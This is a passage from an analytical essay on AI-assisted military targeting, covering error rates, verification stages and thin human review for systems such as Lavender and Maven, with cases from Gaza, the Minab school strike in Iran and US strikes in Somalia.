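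A precaution can be possible without being "feasible". Wolf argues that an army may weigh the number of civilians a precaution would protect against its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff or missed targets. If two in ten proposed targets are wrong, halving the errors spares one in every ten people proposed. If only one in a hundred is wrong, halving the errors spares one in every two hundred, so an army could more easily justify refusing a burdensome precaution.

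The army cannot make this comparison unless it knows how often the system is wrong, so the first precaution Wolf suggests is measuring the error rate. A sample like the one the officers described could therefore help the army meet its legal duty.

An army also has to be clear about which error rate it has measured. Wolf defines the false positive rate as the share of civilians or civilian objects that are classified as targets, but some of his examples use the share of proposed targets that are wrong. If Gaza had 40,000 militants and 2.26 million other residents, wrongly marking 3,700 of those residents would be an error rate of about 0.16% by his definition, but those 3,700 would be 10% of the 37,000 people marked. A system advertised as wrongly flagging "only 1% of civilians" would mark 22,600 civilians in that population.

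Wolf also explains why armies are tempted to lower the threshold. In one of his examples, a person who shows every suspicious feature on a list is a real target 99% of the time, but only half of all real targets show every feature. Accepting people who show 90% of the features would identify more of the other half, but it would also mark more civilians as targets. A commander is supposed to weigh these effects, which requires estimates of both precision and recall.

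### Three stages and three kinds of mistake

Wolf distinguishes legal qualification, which is deciding who may be attacked, from classification, which is deciding who belongs to that group. When a system picks a name from a database and the army looks for that person later, identification and location form another stage. He argues that the duty to verify covers every stage, because careful work at one is wasted if the army is careless at another. During the Kosovo war, for example, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for a different building.

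| Stage | Question | Possible mistake with a system like Lavender | Can an audit of labels find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | May the army attack this group of people? | The army treats civil defence workers as lawful targets | No, because this is a question of law |
| Classification | Does this person belong to the group? | The system marks a militant's brother because they make similar calls | Yes, if reviewers have good evidence and a settled reading |
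| Identification and location | Is this the same person, and is he there? | A militant gives his phone to his brother, and the army follows the phone | No, because the militant's label was correct |

B. told Abraham that most of Lavender's mistakes involved phones the target had given to a son, a brother or "just a random man". In Wolf's scheme, this would be an identification error if Lavender had marked the right man and the army had followed the wrong one. Reviewers who checked only whether the marked man belonged to Hamas would have counted the label as correct. If Lavender was right about 90% of people, and the army then found the right person in 90% of those cases, 81% of the army's attacks would have been aimed at a militant who was there.

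Moving from the list to an attack also depended on human decisions. One officer told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 targets to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The software, called Where's Daddy?, reportedly sent an alert when a marked person entered his family home. An audit of Lavender's labels alone would not show who had chosen which marked people to track.

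### What a 20-second check can catch

The officers said the only check on a junior target before an attack was whether the person was male. Hamas's military wing was thought to have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Officers still had to assess the expected harm to other civilians.

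Wolf measures the value of a human check by its detection rate, the share of the system's wrong labels that the operator catches. Checking a person's sex catches every woman the system marks by mistake, if the operator identifies her correctly, but no civilian men. If a quarter of 3,700 wrongly marked people were women, the check would remove the 925 women and leave 2,775 men. It would also miss the phone errors B. described, because a brother or son also has a male voice.

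At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours. At an hour each, the checks would take 37,000 hours, or about six weeks for 100 analysts working 60 hours a week. One of Abraham's sources defended the short checks by saying that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time in a war. Under Wolf's test, whether that argument holds depends on how many civilians a longer check would spare, which could have been estimated from a few hundred trial reviews.

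B. made a different argument for relying on the machine. Everyone involved had lost people on 7 October, he said, and he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Human analysts might make more mistakes in those circumstances. Wolf agrees that AI does not have to be worse than people at choosing targets. To compare the analysts with the system, the army would have needed to test the analysts blind on the same sample and have independent reviewers judge both. The officers did not describe such a test.

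### A school in Iran and the file behind it

In February 2026, a US strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. According to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, it killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Press reports have blamed an outdated database and an analyst's note that went unseen.

This error differed from marking a helper or former member of Hamas as a militant. A school is a civilian building unless an armed force is using it, and it stays in one place where satellites can photograph it. If the press reports are right, someone could have confirmed the mistake before the strike by comparing the target with its complete file, without inspecting a model or settling a definition. For many people on a list like Lavender's, there might have been no document that could settle whether they counted as militants.

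The role of AI in the Minab strike is unclear. The US military used Maven, a system that combines information from many sources on a digital map and speeds up target selection. On 31 March, Democracy Now! reported that the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a part in the strike. Maven might have proposed the school as a target, displayed an old entry made by people, or played no part in the strike. An inquiry would need to trace where the entry came from and who or what moved it onto the target list. If the database was wrong before any model used it, a more accurate model might have made no difference.

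Faster planning may have left less time for such checks. The technology chief of Palantir, the company that runs Maven, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq had taken 50 to 100 people six months, while in Iran one person had done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours a day, this would be about five minutes per target. The claim is a supplier's boast about planning, so it does not show how long anyone spent checking a particular building.

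### Judging a system by civilian deaths in Somalia

Outsiders who cannot see the labels or the files can still count casualties. Namir Shabibi did this for Somalia in *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation for Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm from airstrikes. He concludes that civilian harm rose when the US military introduced AI to its targeting there, and finds no evidence that AI reduced it.

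Maven reached a base in Somalia in December 2017, a date Shabibi takes from a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Manson also reports that Maven's models were first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. The US had been carrying out raids and drone strikes there for over a decade when Maven arrived, so the periods before and after can be compared.

The main difficulty is that the US military was also carrying out far more strikes. According to The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault*, the military carried out 48 strikes in Obama's eight years in office and 219 in Trump's first four. Trump took office 11 months before Maven arrived. More strikes could kill more civilians even if targeting did not change.

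Dividing deaths by the number of strikes would help but would not isolate the effect of AI. Shabibi notes that the number of US strikes that Maven's algorithms assisted is still classified. The invented figures below show how the total could mislead.

| | Strikes | Civilian deaths | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| After AI, without its help | 40 | 14 | 0.35 |
| After AI, with its help | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

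Total deaths rise from 2 to 15, and deaths per strike from 0.2 to 0.3, even though the strikes that used AI are the safest. The same totals could arise if the strikes that used AI were the most dangerous. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need a record of which strikes used the system and what it contributed to each one.

The death toll is also disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that in early 2020 the US military's Africa Command said all its strikes and raids in Somalia over more than a decade had caused two civilian casualties. The command's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, alleging that US and allied attacks had killed or injured at least 18 civilians. Airwars put the number of deaths far higher than the official count. An analyst using the official figures would have very few cases from which to detect any effect of AI.

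Even a reliable count would not measure labelling errors, because a strike on a correctly labelled militant may also hit his family, and some civilians who are wrongly labelled may never be attacked. Shabibi's finding is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that AI made strikes in Somalia safer than for the claim that its classifier made them more dangerous. An army that says AI protects civilians should be able to show fewer deaths per strike, and it has the records to do so.

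Individual strikes can show more. In 2019, US forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

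Maven's label may have been correct, because there was a vehicle, and an audit of vehicle detection would count it as a success. Deciding that the people inside were a threat was a separate step, and Shabibi does not say that Maven made that decision. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Manson's book, so anyone who studied civilian deaths before then would not have known to count the strike as AI-assisted.

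US officials have linked AI to particular strikes at least once. Airwars reports that the chief technology officer of US Central Command said Maven had helped identify the targets of a group of strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted that these strikes had caused one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. An investigator would still need to know what Maven had detected where he died to establish whether a wrong label led to his death.
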